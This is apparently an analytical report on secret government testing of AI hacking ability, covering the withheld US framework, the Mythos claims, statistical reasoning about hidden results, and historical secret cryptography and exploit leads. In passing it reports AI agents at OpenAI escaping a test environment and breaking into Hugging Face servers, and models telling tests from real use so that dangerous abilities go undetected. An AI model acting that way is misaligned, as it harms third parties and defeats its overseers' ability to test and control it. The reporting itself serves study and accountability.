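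The science office released the first documents, 132 pages, in mid-September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, found nearly all of the content blacked out, as he reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He could learn from the pages only that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. CBS News had confirmed a few days earlier that the framework was still unpublished.

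On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records, and the government answered in a letter dated 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small outlet that worked from the letter and its attached index. It says the agencies found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, on the ground that no part could reasonably be separated and released.

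Courts expect agencies that withhold records to supply an index describing each one. According to Bot Mutiny, the government's index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order from May about legal authority. The other 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are emails to AI companies and one letter from the Commerce Department, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

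If Bot Mutiny describes the index correctly, officials were approving partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still doing so six weeks after. The government was already treating at least one model as covered. The agencies announced none of this in a press release. It came out only because a lawsuit required them to describe what they were withholding.

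The government's grounds for withholding the framework also seem inconsistent with what the official told Axios in August. The official defended keeping the framework private but implied that it was unclassified. The government cites three exemptions, including the one for properly classified national security information, and officials claim in the letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been speaking loosely, only part of the document may be classified, or someone may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

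### Mythos and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the best-known claim about a secret American test. He told a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command.

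An unnamed US official gave AP a narrower account on 23 June. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, the AP story carried by Seattle television station KIRO 7, reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can secure important software. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

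"Broke into" and "identified vulnerabilities" describe different stages of an attack. An attacker may be unable to reach a vulnerability, or other defences may make it useless. Ordinary scanning software without AI can list known, unrepaired flaws across a large network within hours. If Mythos did only that, the result was unremarkable, but it was one of the most important on record if Mythos found previously unknown flaws and used them to take control of the systems.

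The official's account does not rule out the second possibility. Mythos may have exploited the flaws later, or human testers may have done so using what it had found. The official also didn't address Warner's "almost all". Rudd may have told Warner that Mythos found a way into almost every system, which Warner then shortened to "broke into". Or Rudd may have said exactly what Warner repeated, and the official may have chosen to describe only the mildest part.

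Both men had an interest in how the findings were described. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release. A frightening example helped his case. The official was talking about weaknesses in the government's own secret networks, and a modest description would embarrass the government less and be less useful to an enemy. Warner at least gave his name and his source, but he was passing on a conversation, and nobody has published Rudd's own words.

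The table applies the five facts that a reader needs in order to interpret any hacking result.

| | Warner, 11 June | Unnamed official, 23 June | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | "Almost all of our classified systems" | Highly sensitive and secure government systems | How many systems, of what kind, how up to date, and whether anyone was defending them |
| Starting access | Nothing | Nothing | Whether Mythos began outside the network, inside it, with a password, or with source code |
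| Help | Nothing | Anthropic worked with intelligence agencies | Who steered the model, what tools it had, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Budget | "Hours" | "Within hours" | Whether this means hours per system or in total, and how much computing it took |
| Attempts | Nothing | Nothing | How many runs there were and how many failed |

The most important missing detail is probably what access Mythos started with. Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the internet, and much of their security depends on that separation. A tester working with the networks' owners could be let in. In that case, Mythos may have shown that the networks are weak on the inside, which is worrying if a spy or a corrupt employee gets that far, but the test would not show that a hacker abroad could reach them.

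"Almost all" has no denominator, so it could mean nine of ten systems that the testers picked because they were old, or 900 of 1,000 picked at random. "System" is also vague, since it can refer to a single application or to a network with thousands of users. Neither account gives the date of the test or the version of Mythos used.

The Next Web describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to see how well its defences hold. AP's story refers only to a testing exercise. Red teams usually exploit the flaws they find, while a survey for flaws may stop at a list, so The Next Web's term makes Warner's version seem more likely without adding any evidence for it.

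UK AISI judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously tested, so a striking result against government networks would not be surprising. But more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking it to lift the export-control directive, which gave them a reason to play down how unusual the models were. If they were right, the result may have been due more to weaknesses in the government's networks than to any exceptional ability in Mythos.

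Together, the two accounts support the claim that Mythos found some flaws in some classified systems within hours, with the cooperation of the systems' owners. Any stronger claim depends on one senator's report of a single conversation.

### "Not years, it is months"

In a June 2026 statement on the threat from AI in cybersecurity, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, put the time scale at "not years, it is months". The alliance published this conclusion without the evidence behind it, unlike the Mythos disclosure, in which the public learned of a particular test but almost none of its conditions.

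Such a statement has some value because the agencies that issue it can see classified results and risk their credibility if the months pass and nothing happens. But the five signatures are not five independent confirmations, since the allies share intelligence and may all have relied on the same few tests. Those could include the Mythos test on classified systems, or published British work that outsiders have already taken into account. A reader who treats the statement as new evidence may therefore be counting those results twice.

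To check the forecast later, readers also need to know what was supposed to happen within months. A prediction that the number of AI-assisted attacks will rise is much more likely to come true than one that AI systems will break into defended networks without human help.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The White House defends the secrecy partly by saying that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to withhold the test material, which may include unfixed flaws and would no longer work as a test if it leaked. It is harder to judge whether the threshold should also be secret. If it is a score on secret tasks, the public would learn little from it, and a developer who knew it might try to keep a model just below it.

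Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues that specific restrictions could protect them and that nothing justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. OpenAI and Magic already publish written descriptions of their thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities without releasing the underlying tests. Cooley notes that the European Union's AI Act has public criteria for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. The NSA could likewise describe the kind of attack that makes a model "covered" while keeping the test tasks secret.

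A Semafor columnist makes a more candid argument for secrecy. He thinks nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start on what is coming. That could help with both attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. This explains the secrecy better than concern for public safety does, and it fits an order that puts the NSA in charge.

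But it justifies hiding what a model can do to particular targets, and the disputed document is a set of rules for companies. The columnist also believes the government has little to hide so far. If he is right, it is hard to see how releasing seven pages of procedure could gravely damage national security. He acknowledges the objection that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

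The government has a more practical argument for withholding the names of trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, officials say the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A public list would also show criminals which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool worth stealing. The best reply is that the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming them. Protect Democracy has asked for both the criteria and the names, because a company left out of the scheme currently cannot find out why.

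Protect Democracy's case is mainly about accountability. It argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, courts cannot review them, and the public cannot tell whether officials approve models on their merits or as favours. The complaint also makes a safety argument. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. Protect Democracy argues that the field learns through this kind of disclosure, and that independent evaluators can't know whether the government's secret tests check for the same failure.

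The government could object that OpenAI was describing an attack that had ended, whereas the NSA will want to use its tests again. Those tests may also involve flaws in systems that are still running. That is a fair reason to withhold transcripts, but not much of a reason to withhold results. UK AISI reports how models did on its cyber ranges while keeping much of the test material private, despite its close ties to the security services. Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, became its interim director in September 2025.

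Homeland Security Newswire also objects that evaluations are meant to build trust, which a secret one cannot do. If no outsider can examine the method, people have to take the word of the White House and the companies. However, the order's stated aims are to encourage innovation, protect American technology and harden computer systems against attack. Secret tests can serve all three, and the order does not promise to reassure the public. A hospital that receives a fix for a software flaw, for example, is safer whether or not it knows which model found the flaw. The criticism still applies whenever officials cite the tests as a reason for the public to feel safe.

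The critics AP interviewed in November fear that, because CAISSI's staff answer to the White House, officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A better-funded centre would probably run better tests, but as long as it publishes nothing, outsiders would have no way to tell whether someone had changed the findings.

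## What can be inferred when results are missing?

One verified public success shows that some AI system can perform a hacking task, even when other results are missing. To judge how reliably AI can perform it, a reader also needs to know about the failures and the total number of tests.

### What a single success establishes

When an AI system completes a task, it shows that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats such an ability as a lower bound on what the system can do. Secret results cannot reduce this lower bound, because even a hundred classified failures at the same task would not change the fact that the system completed it publicly.

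A success also shows that the ability existed by a certain date. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found and patched planted flaws in August 2025, so AI systems could do that by then. An intelligence agency may have had such a system earlier, but classified results could not show that the ability arrived later. Whether a particular army has the ability depends on whether it can get such a system. It could probably get the finalists' systems, because DARPA says their code is open source, but it would also need access to suitable language models.

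A successful test run establishes a model's minimum ability only under the conditions of the test. Kimi K3 completed one of ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, but this doesn't establish a minimum for its ability to attack a real company with a security team on duty.

A single success may also depend partly on human help. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to step in once, avoidably, after the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. The researchers defend such one-off experiments as early warnings, since testers need large samples only to measure average performance. They concede that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and that human help can make an agent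 look more independent than it was. They also note that accounts of such experiments often come only from the people who ran them. A claimed success reliably establishes a minimum level of ability only once someone else has been able to check it.

Published failures don't establish the upper limit of a model's ability, because testers can fail to elicit an ability the model has. For that reason, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats a claim that a model cannot do something as only as reliable as the effort put into the test. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A failure after months of serious testing is still better evidence of inability than a failure after one afternoon.

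### Putting bounds on a success rate

Suppose AI systems competed against human teams in ten contests. The organisers of six published the results, and AI beat the median human team in three of those six. The share of all ten contests in which AI beat the median team is then between 3/10, if it fell short in all four unpublished contests, and 7/10, if it beat the median team in all four. The published results alone cannot narrow this range.

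The economist Charles Manski developed this way of handling missing data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits the overall rate into an observed part and a missing part. In the example, where *u* is AI's unknown success rate in the unpublished contests, the sum is:

overall rate = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × *u*) = 0.3 + 0.4*u*

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The width of this range, 0.4, equals the share of results that are missing. Collecting more results doesn't narrow the range if the same share is missing. With 1,000 contests, 600 of them published and AI ahead in 300 of those, the range would still be 0.3 to 0.7. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, stresses that this problem is distinct from the error caused by a small sample.

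A reader can narrow the range by assuming something about the missing contests:

| Assumption about the four unpublished contests | AI's true share in all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 3/10 to 7/10 |
| AI did as well as in the published ones | 5/10 |
| AI did no better than in the published ones | 3/10 to 5/10 |
| AI did at least as well as in the published ones | 5/10 to 7/10 |

People make the second assumption whenever they quote "three out of six" as AI's success rate. Statisticians call it "missing at random", and Manski thinks it is rarely credible unless the data come from a well-run randomised experiment. Contest organisers don't choose at random which results to publish. An organiser whose sponsors sell AI tools might hide the contests in which AI did badly, which would support the third assumption. An army might classify a contest because AI did well, which would support the fourth.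 If the ten contests had both kinds of organiser, neither the third nor the fourth assumption would be safe.

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that the true value is the same across several groups. In Manski's example, three doctors' patients have chances of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1, respectively. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. The equivalent for hacking would be to assume that AI does equally well in American and Chinese contests, which is hard to defend when the targets, rules and opponents differ. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

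Critics object that the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers and gave them up for this reason. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, objects instead that researchers who report only the bounds leave out other things they know. It is therefore better to report the counts, such as "three of six published, four missing", alongside the range.

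A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a bank puts the chance of an AI-assisted break-in this year at 30 to 70 percent. A break-in would cost $10 million, and a defence that would prevent it costs $4 million. If the true chance is 30 percent, buying the defence costs $1 million more than the expected loss. If the true chance is 70 percent, going without it costs $3 million more on average than buying it. Manski favours the choice whose worst possible mistake is smallest, which here is buying the defence.

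These inferences require knowing how many results are missing. If the example had 94 hidden contests instead of four, the range would run from 3 to 97 percent. The Atlantic Council's count of Chinese hacking contests gives outsiders a starting point, but the US government doesn't even have to disclose how many models it has tested in secret.

### Silence and leaks

Sometimes outsiders know that a secret test took place but have no result. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out what the silence is worth:

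new odds of success = old odds × (chance of this evidence after a success ÷ chance of this evidence after a failure)

If an agency hides every result, silence is certain whether the AI succeeded or failed. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so silence doesn't change the odds that the AI succeeded. The economist Paul Milgrom calls such evidence "neutral". In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), he shows that evidence leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged, whatever they believed before, only if it is equally likely in every case.

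If successes leak more often than failures, a leak makes it more likely that a secret test succeeded, and the absence of one makes it less likely. Suppose 100 of 200 secret tests succeeded, so that a reader who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 50 percent chance of success. After 30 of the successes, someone tells a reporter that the AI did something remarkable. The same happens after 10 of the failures, because a partial result sounded impressive or the source misunderstood it. Since 30 of the 40 leaks come from real successes, a test that leaks has a 75 percent chance of having succeeded. The other 160 tests include 70 successes, so a test with no leak has about a 44 percent chance.

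Silence lowers the probability so little because most successes don't leak either. If leaks were ten times rarer, at 3 percent of successes and 1 percent of failures, a leak would still raise the probability to 75 percent, but silence would lower it only to 49.5 percent. An agency that keeps secrets well is closer to this second case.

Outsiders can infer more from silence about an ability that would have to show up many times. Suppose they know of ten tests and think it equally likely that all ten succeeded or all ten failed. At the original leak rates of 30 percent for a success and 10 percent for a failure, ten successes would all stay secret about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10) and ten failures about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). Silence about all ten would therefore cut the probability that they succeeded from 50 to about 7 percent. This assumes that each test leaks independently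 of the others. If the same small team ran all ten under the same security, silence about ten tests might be little more informative than silence about one.

Leaks are weaker evidence if the source may exaggerate. Suppose some insiders want AI to sound dangerous, so false reports of a remarkable success now leak after 20 of the 100 failures instead of 10. Only 30 of the 50 leaks are then true, so a leak raises the probability of a success to 60 percent instead of 75. If such reports leak as often after failures as after successes, a leak doesn't change the probability at all. Senator Warner's remark that Mythos "broke into" classified systems is a real leak, and its strength as evidence depends on how likely he would have been to say the same if Mythos had only found flaws.

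The starting probability also matters. A reader who gave success only a 10 percent chance should move to 25 percent after the first kind of leak, not to 75 percent.

The rates here are invented, and outsiders have no good way to measure the real ones. They can still ask whether a success would have been much more likely to leak than a failure. If they have no reason to think so, they shouldn't infer anything from the absence of a leak.

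### Several reports of one test

Two leaks should be more convincing than one if they are independent. In the example without exaggeration, each leak triples the odds of success, so two independent leaks multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability from 50 percent to 90 percent. But if all the reports come from the same official, the probability should stay at 75 percent, the level after one leak.

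This also happens with published research. Kapoor and colleagues note that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts have all cited the same graph, from the testing organisation METR, as evidence that AI abilities are growing quickly. A reader who sees that graph in ten reports has still seen only one set of measurements.

Jackson and colleagues describe a spying campaign in which AI reportedly did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. They rely on an investigation by Anthropic, the company whose model the group used, so their paper doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's findings. Bengio and colleagues write that there is more evidence of AI in real attacks, but they also cite analyses by AI companies, so their report may partly rest on the same investigations.

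Separate tests can also overlap. If two laboratories test the same model on the same practice network, and that network has a public walkthrough, their agreement adds little evidence about how the model would do on other networks.

Jackson and colleagues propose combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as new information arrives. This helps in practice partly because an analyst who draws the links has to decide whether two reports come from the same test.

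### Why those who may speak stay silent

Economists argue that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He gains nothing by hiding the number, so he discloses it. Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman whose customers can tell when he is withholding information.

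This result is called unravelling. A company that sells AI tools for break-in testing is in much the same position as the apple seller. If customers know that it has tested its product and could publish the score at no cost, they should take its silence to mean the score was poor.

A company's silence suggests a low score only if the company wants to look strong. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant may see a high hacking score as bad news because it could bring restrictions, and in that case silence would suggest a high score. A government's silence is even harder to interpret, because the government may want to look strong to deter its rivals or weak so that they relax, and outsiders often can't tell which.

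The argument also requires outsiders to know that the result exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their company's earnings. One of his explanations was that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose. Unravelling fails when people who have no evidence cannot prove that they have none, a point that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces through Dye's model and several later ones.

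A vendor's silence is a worse sign when outsiders are more confident that it has a result to report. Suppose AI hacking products would score anywhere from 0 to 100 on some test, with every score equally likely. Half the vendors have never run the test, and customers can't tell which half. The untested products would average 50, so a vendor with a score of 30 does better to keep quiet and pass as untested. Vendors end up publishing scores above about 41 and hiding lower ones, and customers expect about 41 from any silent vendor. If customers knew that only a tenth of vendors were untested, that threshold would fall to about 24.

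*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers these cases with one model, in which the holder of a result faces a disclosure cost that outsiders can't see. Dye's case corresponds to a cost that is either zero or infinite. An infinite cost can also represent a legal ban. An official who would go to prison for releasing a result stays silent whether the result is good or bad, so outsiders who know about the ban learn nothing from the silence.

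A company's silence is generally more informative than an intelligence agency's, because companies are usually free to publish their results and agencies usually are not. But a company cannot publish classified findings that the NSA has shared with it, so outsiders can infer nothing from the absence of such findings in its system card. Governments can also declassify a result when it suits them, so they are not always obliged to stay silent.

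The model of Bertomeu and colleagues also allows the cost of publishing to depend on the result, which is likely in hacking. Suppose a firm's best result would be worth 90 to its reputation, but publishing it would reveal zero-days worth 80, leaving a net gain of 10. A mediocre result worth 50 that costs 5 to publish would bring a net gain of 45. If outsiders would value a silent firm at 30, the firm would publish the mediocre result but withhold the excellent one. A firm may therefore be silent because its results are excellent or because they are poor.

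Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' forecasts of company earnings and found that a substantial share of the forecasts contained bad news. Under classic models of disclosure, this shouldn't happen, but hidden costs that vary from firm to firm can explain it. So when a vendor publishes a weakness in its AI product, that doesn't prove it has published everything.

### Selective publication

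A holder of test results who isn't limited to publishing all or none of them can publish only the favorable ones. In one version of Milgrom's model, a salesman reports the facts that help his case and leaves out the rest.

Readers can't calculate an agent's success rate from its published successes unless the vendor also discloses how many targets it tried. Suppose one vendor tries its agent on 40 networks whose owners have agreed to the test, gets into eight, and publishes eight case studies. A second vendor tries eight networks, gets into all of them, and also publishes eight case studies. The public record looks the same for both, although the first agent succeeded 20 percent of the time and the second every time. The case studies still show that each agent broke into at least eight networks.

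Selective publication is more misleading when the result is a ranking, because rankings depend partly on luck. If an agent that is no better than its rivals enters 20 contests in which placing is pure chance, it has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finishing in the top 5 percent at least once. Its maker can then make an average agent look exceptional by publishing only that finish.

Publishing only favourable results is much harder when the organiser has announced the test and its rules beforehand. DARPA announced both months before its final, so it could not easily have concealed the contest if the programs had found nothing. A company that tests its own agent in private can leave out a bad result without outsiders knowing that there was a test.

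## How far ahead of public knowledge have secret programmes been?

The record of earlier secret programmes can provide a starting probability for judging a rumour that an agency's AI is far ahead of the public's. In a few cases from cryptography and hacking, both the secret and its dates later became public. The lead, meaning the time between the secret discovery and the public one, ranged from roughly zero to about 16 years.

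| Case | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Lead | Secret came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| RSA encryption | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years or more | 1994 |
| Flame's forged certificate | Probably 2007 to 2009 | 2007, for the same type of attack | None for the type of attack | 2012 |
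| EternalBlue | By about 2012 | March 2017, after a theft | At least 5 years | 2017 |

### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a different one for unlocking them. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed the idea in a secret 1970 report. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis's version was "thoroughly impractical" and proved only that such a system could exist.

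Two of Ellis's colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, made it practical. O'Reilly lists their internal reports, Cocks's from 1973 and Williamson's from 1974 and 1976. Cocks had essentially found RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman later announced publicly. The Aperiodical puts his lead at four years. Williamson's 1974 method closely resembled the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

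GCHQ officially disclosed its discovery in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Diffie accepts GCHQ's claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, though an agency that claims a discovery 20 years late could be backdating it. A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange could find only retyped copies of the main GCHQ papers, but thinks a December 1977 memo by Ellis, released by the NSA, confirms the dates. Ellis wrote the memo after the public discovery, so it supports the earlier dates without proving them.

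The memo also suggests that GCHQ had done little with its lead. Seven years after his first report, Ellis wrote that the technique had only "now reached the phase" at which people were considering applications. Many of them worried that an impostor could send false messages. By then, Diffie and Hellman had introduced the idea of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, so public researchers may already have overtaken GCHQ on that problem.

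### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest lead in the table belonged to a company, IBM. Around 1974, after a banking customer asked for a way to protect cash-machine traffic, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking such ciphers. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and tracks how the difference changes through the cipher.

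This works because the key drops out of the difference. DES mixes message bits with key bits using an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If *a* and *b* are matching pieces of the two messages and *k* is the piece of key mixed into both, then:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference at this point without knowing *k*. The cipher's next step scrambles the difference, but some results are more likely than others, and with enough pairs the attacker can use those uneven odds to work out the key.

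*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that Coppersmith and the rest of the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had built DES to resist it. Some of the ideas first appeared publicly in 1988. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work that year, and papers setting out the method followed from 1990. Their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, presents it as a new type of attack.

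After talks with the NSA, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret. Explaining the design of DES would have revealed the technique, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith doesn't say when the NSA learned of it, so the agency's lead may have been longer than IBM's.

Many outsiders took IBM's silence about the design of DES as a sign of a deliberate weakness, but the company was hiding a strength. Outsiders could still study the cipher itself, and researchers worked out several of the design rules from it before Coppersmith published them. They can't study a secret AI hacking tool this way unless someone catches it in use.

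### Flame

Flame was spyware that investigators discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. Malware experts were nearly certain that one or more states had built it, and unnamed officials told the Washington Post that it was a joint American and Israeli project. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which required a valid Microsoft signature.

Its makers got one by exploiting a weakness in MD5, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short "fingerprint". They prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one malicious. Microsoft's system signed the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the malicious one.

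Academics published the first MD5 collision (two inputs with the same fingerprint) in 2004. In 2007 they published the more flexible kind that Flame needed, and in 2009 a free tool for making such collisions. Stevens (2013) found in *Counter-Cryptanalysis* that Flame used a variant nobody had seen before. The malicious certificate was valid from 19 February 2010. Stevens, who helped develop the tool, guesses that the certificate's makers started work on the attack after the 2007 publication and before the tool's release.

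The attack variant used in the Flame malware seemed less impressive after closer study. In 2012 Stevens told his institute, CWI in Amsterdam, that it had "required world-class cryptanalysis". *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, which he later wrote with Fillinger, estimates that the variant took about 2^49.3 basic computations, against 2^44.55 for the published method, or some 27 times as much work. They found significant expertise but "no indications at all of superior techniques".

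Fillinger and Stevens see no reason why the makers would have held back a better method, since nobody outside knew then that a single certificate could reveal the method used to forge it. Makers who feared exposure could also have used the public tool.

Flame's makers therefore had no visible lead in mathematics, but they had found a Microsoft licensing service that still signed with MD5. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 and had overlooked this service. The spyware then went unnoticed for about two years or longer.

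### How long private exploits last

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story, draws on former NSA employees and reports that the agency used it for more than five years. The story appeared in May 2017, so this figure establishes only that the NSA had the exploit by about early 2012. Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, thinks the discovery came after 2010.

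After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April, as CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc for years* recounts. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals. The NSA's lead ended because the tool was stolen, not because someone else had found the flaw independently, so five years is a minimum. The tool wasn't fully usable for all of that time, though, because at first it crashed so many target computers that operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

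*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the American research organisation RAND, gives better evidence about ordinary exploits than a single exploit that caused a worldwide crisis. Through a personal research connection, Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a group they call BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The public still didn't know about more than half of the flaws these exploits used.

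The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after someone at BUSBY discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year, and less than 1 percent in 90 days. Over the 14 years, outsiders found 40 percent.

Severe flaws were not fixed sooner than minor ones (The Intercept, 2017), but Ablon and Bogart caution that they may have had too few cases to detect a difference.

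BUSBY's records are incomplete because the group removed another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive to share. If there were 30, the full collection had 237. Outsiders would then have found about 35 percent of the collection if they had found none of the missing exploits, and 48 percent if they had found all of them. The lower end is more likely, since a group has less reason to withhold an exploit that outsiders already know about.

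It is harder to tell how well BUSBY represents anyone else. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the collection small and "potentially idiosyncratic". It also points out that critics of government stockpiling worry most about rediscovery by rival spy agencies, but RAND could measure only rediscovery by the public. Ablon and Bogart assumed that the public could stand in for rivals, and they concede that this assumption is weak.

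Other estimates are lower. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average life at about one year and the maximum at three. A separate RAND study of catalogued flaws found that those in IT infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software. Public catalogues leave out flaws that are still secret, which would tend to shorten the average. Even in BUSBY's records, flaws bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so an agency that buys its exploits may have a much shorter lead than one that finds its own.

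All of these exploits also date from before AI systems could find large numbers of software flaws. If defenders' AI now finds flaws that used to go unnoticed for years, private exploits will not last as long as BUSBY's did. But attackers could use the same AI to replace lost exploits faster, so their stockpiles might not shrink.

### Which secrets come out

The cases in the table are not a fair sample of secret discoveries. Suppose agencies made 20, ten with a lead of one year and ten with a lead of ten years, for an average of 5.5 years. The long leads make better stories, so five of them eventually become public but only one of the short ones does. An outsider who averages the six known cases gets 8.5 years.

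Agencies also have little reason to release a paper showing that their staff discovered something two years after it appeared in a journal. GCHQ and Coppersmith could both claim to have discovered something first. Flame is in the table only because investigators found it, and it is the case in which the state's technique turned out to be worse than the public one.

A different bias makes leads look too short. If an agency discovered a technique in 1990 and has kept it secret, its lead is now more than 35 years, but no table can include it. The former NSA director Keith Alexander told the Washington Post that the government notifies software makers of about 90 percent of the flaws it discovers. If he is right, the rest presumably include the flaws the agency most wanted to keep.

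Nobody can say which bias is larger, so the average of the known leads has little meaning. BUSBY's collection is less affected, because the group handed over most of its exploits whether or not they had become famous. Ablon and Bogart's statistical method also counts the exploits that are still secret. No such collection exists for discoveries like differential cryptanalysis, so the known cases show that a lead of about 15 years is possible but not how common such leads are.

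### A lead in models and a lead in operations

An agency could be ahead in AI hacking through a lead in models, meaning its AI system is more capable than any the public knows about, or a lead in operations, meaning it can do more against real targets than outsiders can, perhaps with the same model. IBM's lead over public cryptographers was in knowledge, which is closer to a lead in models. GCHQ also had a lead in knowledge but lost it before making much use of it. Flame's makers had a lead in operations without better mathematics.

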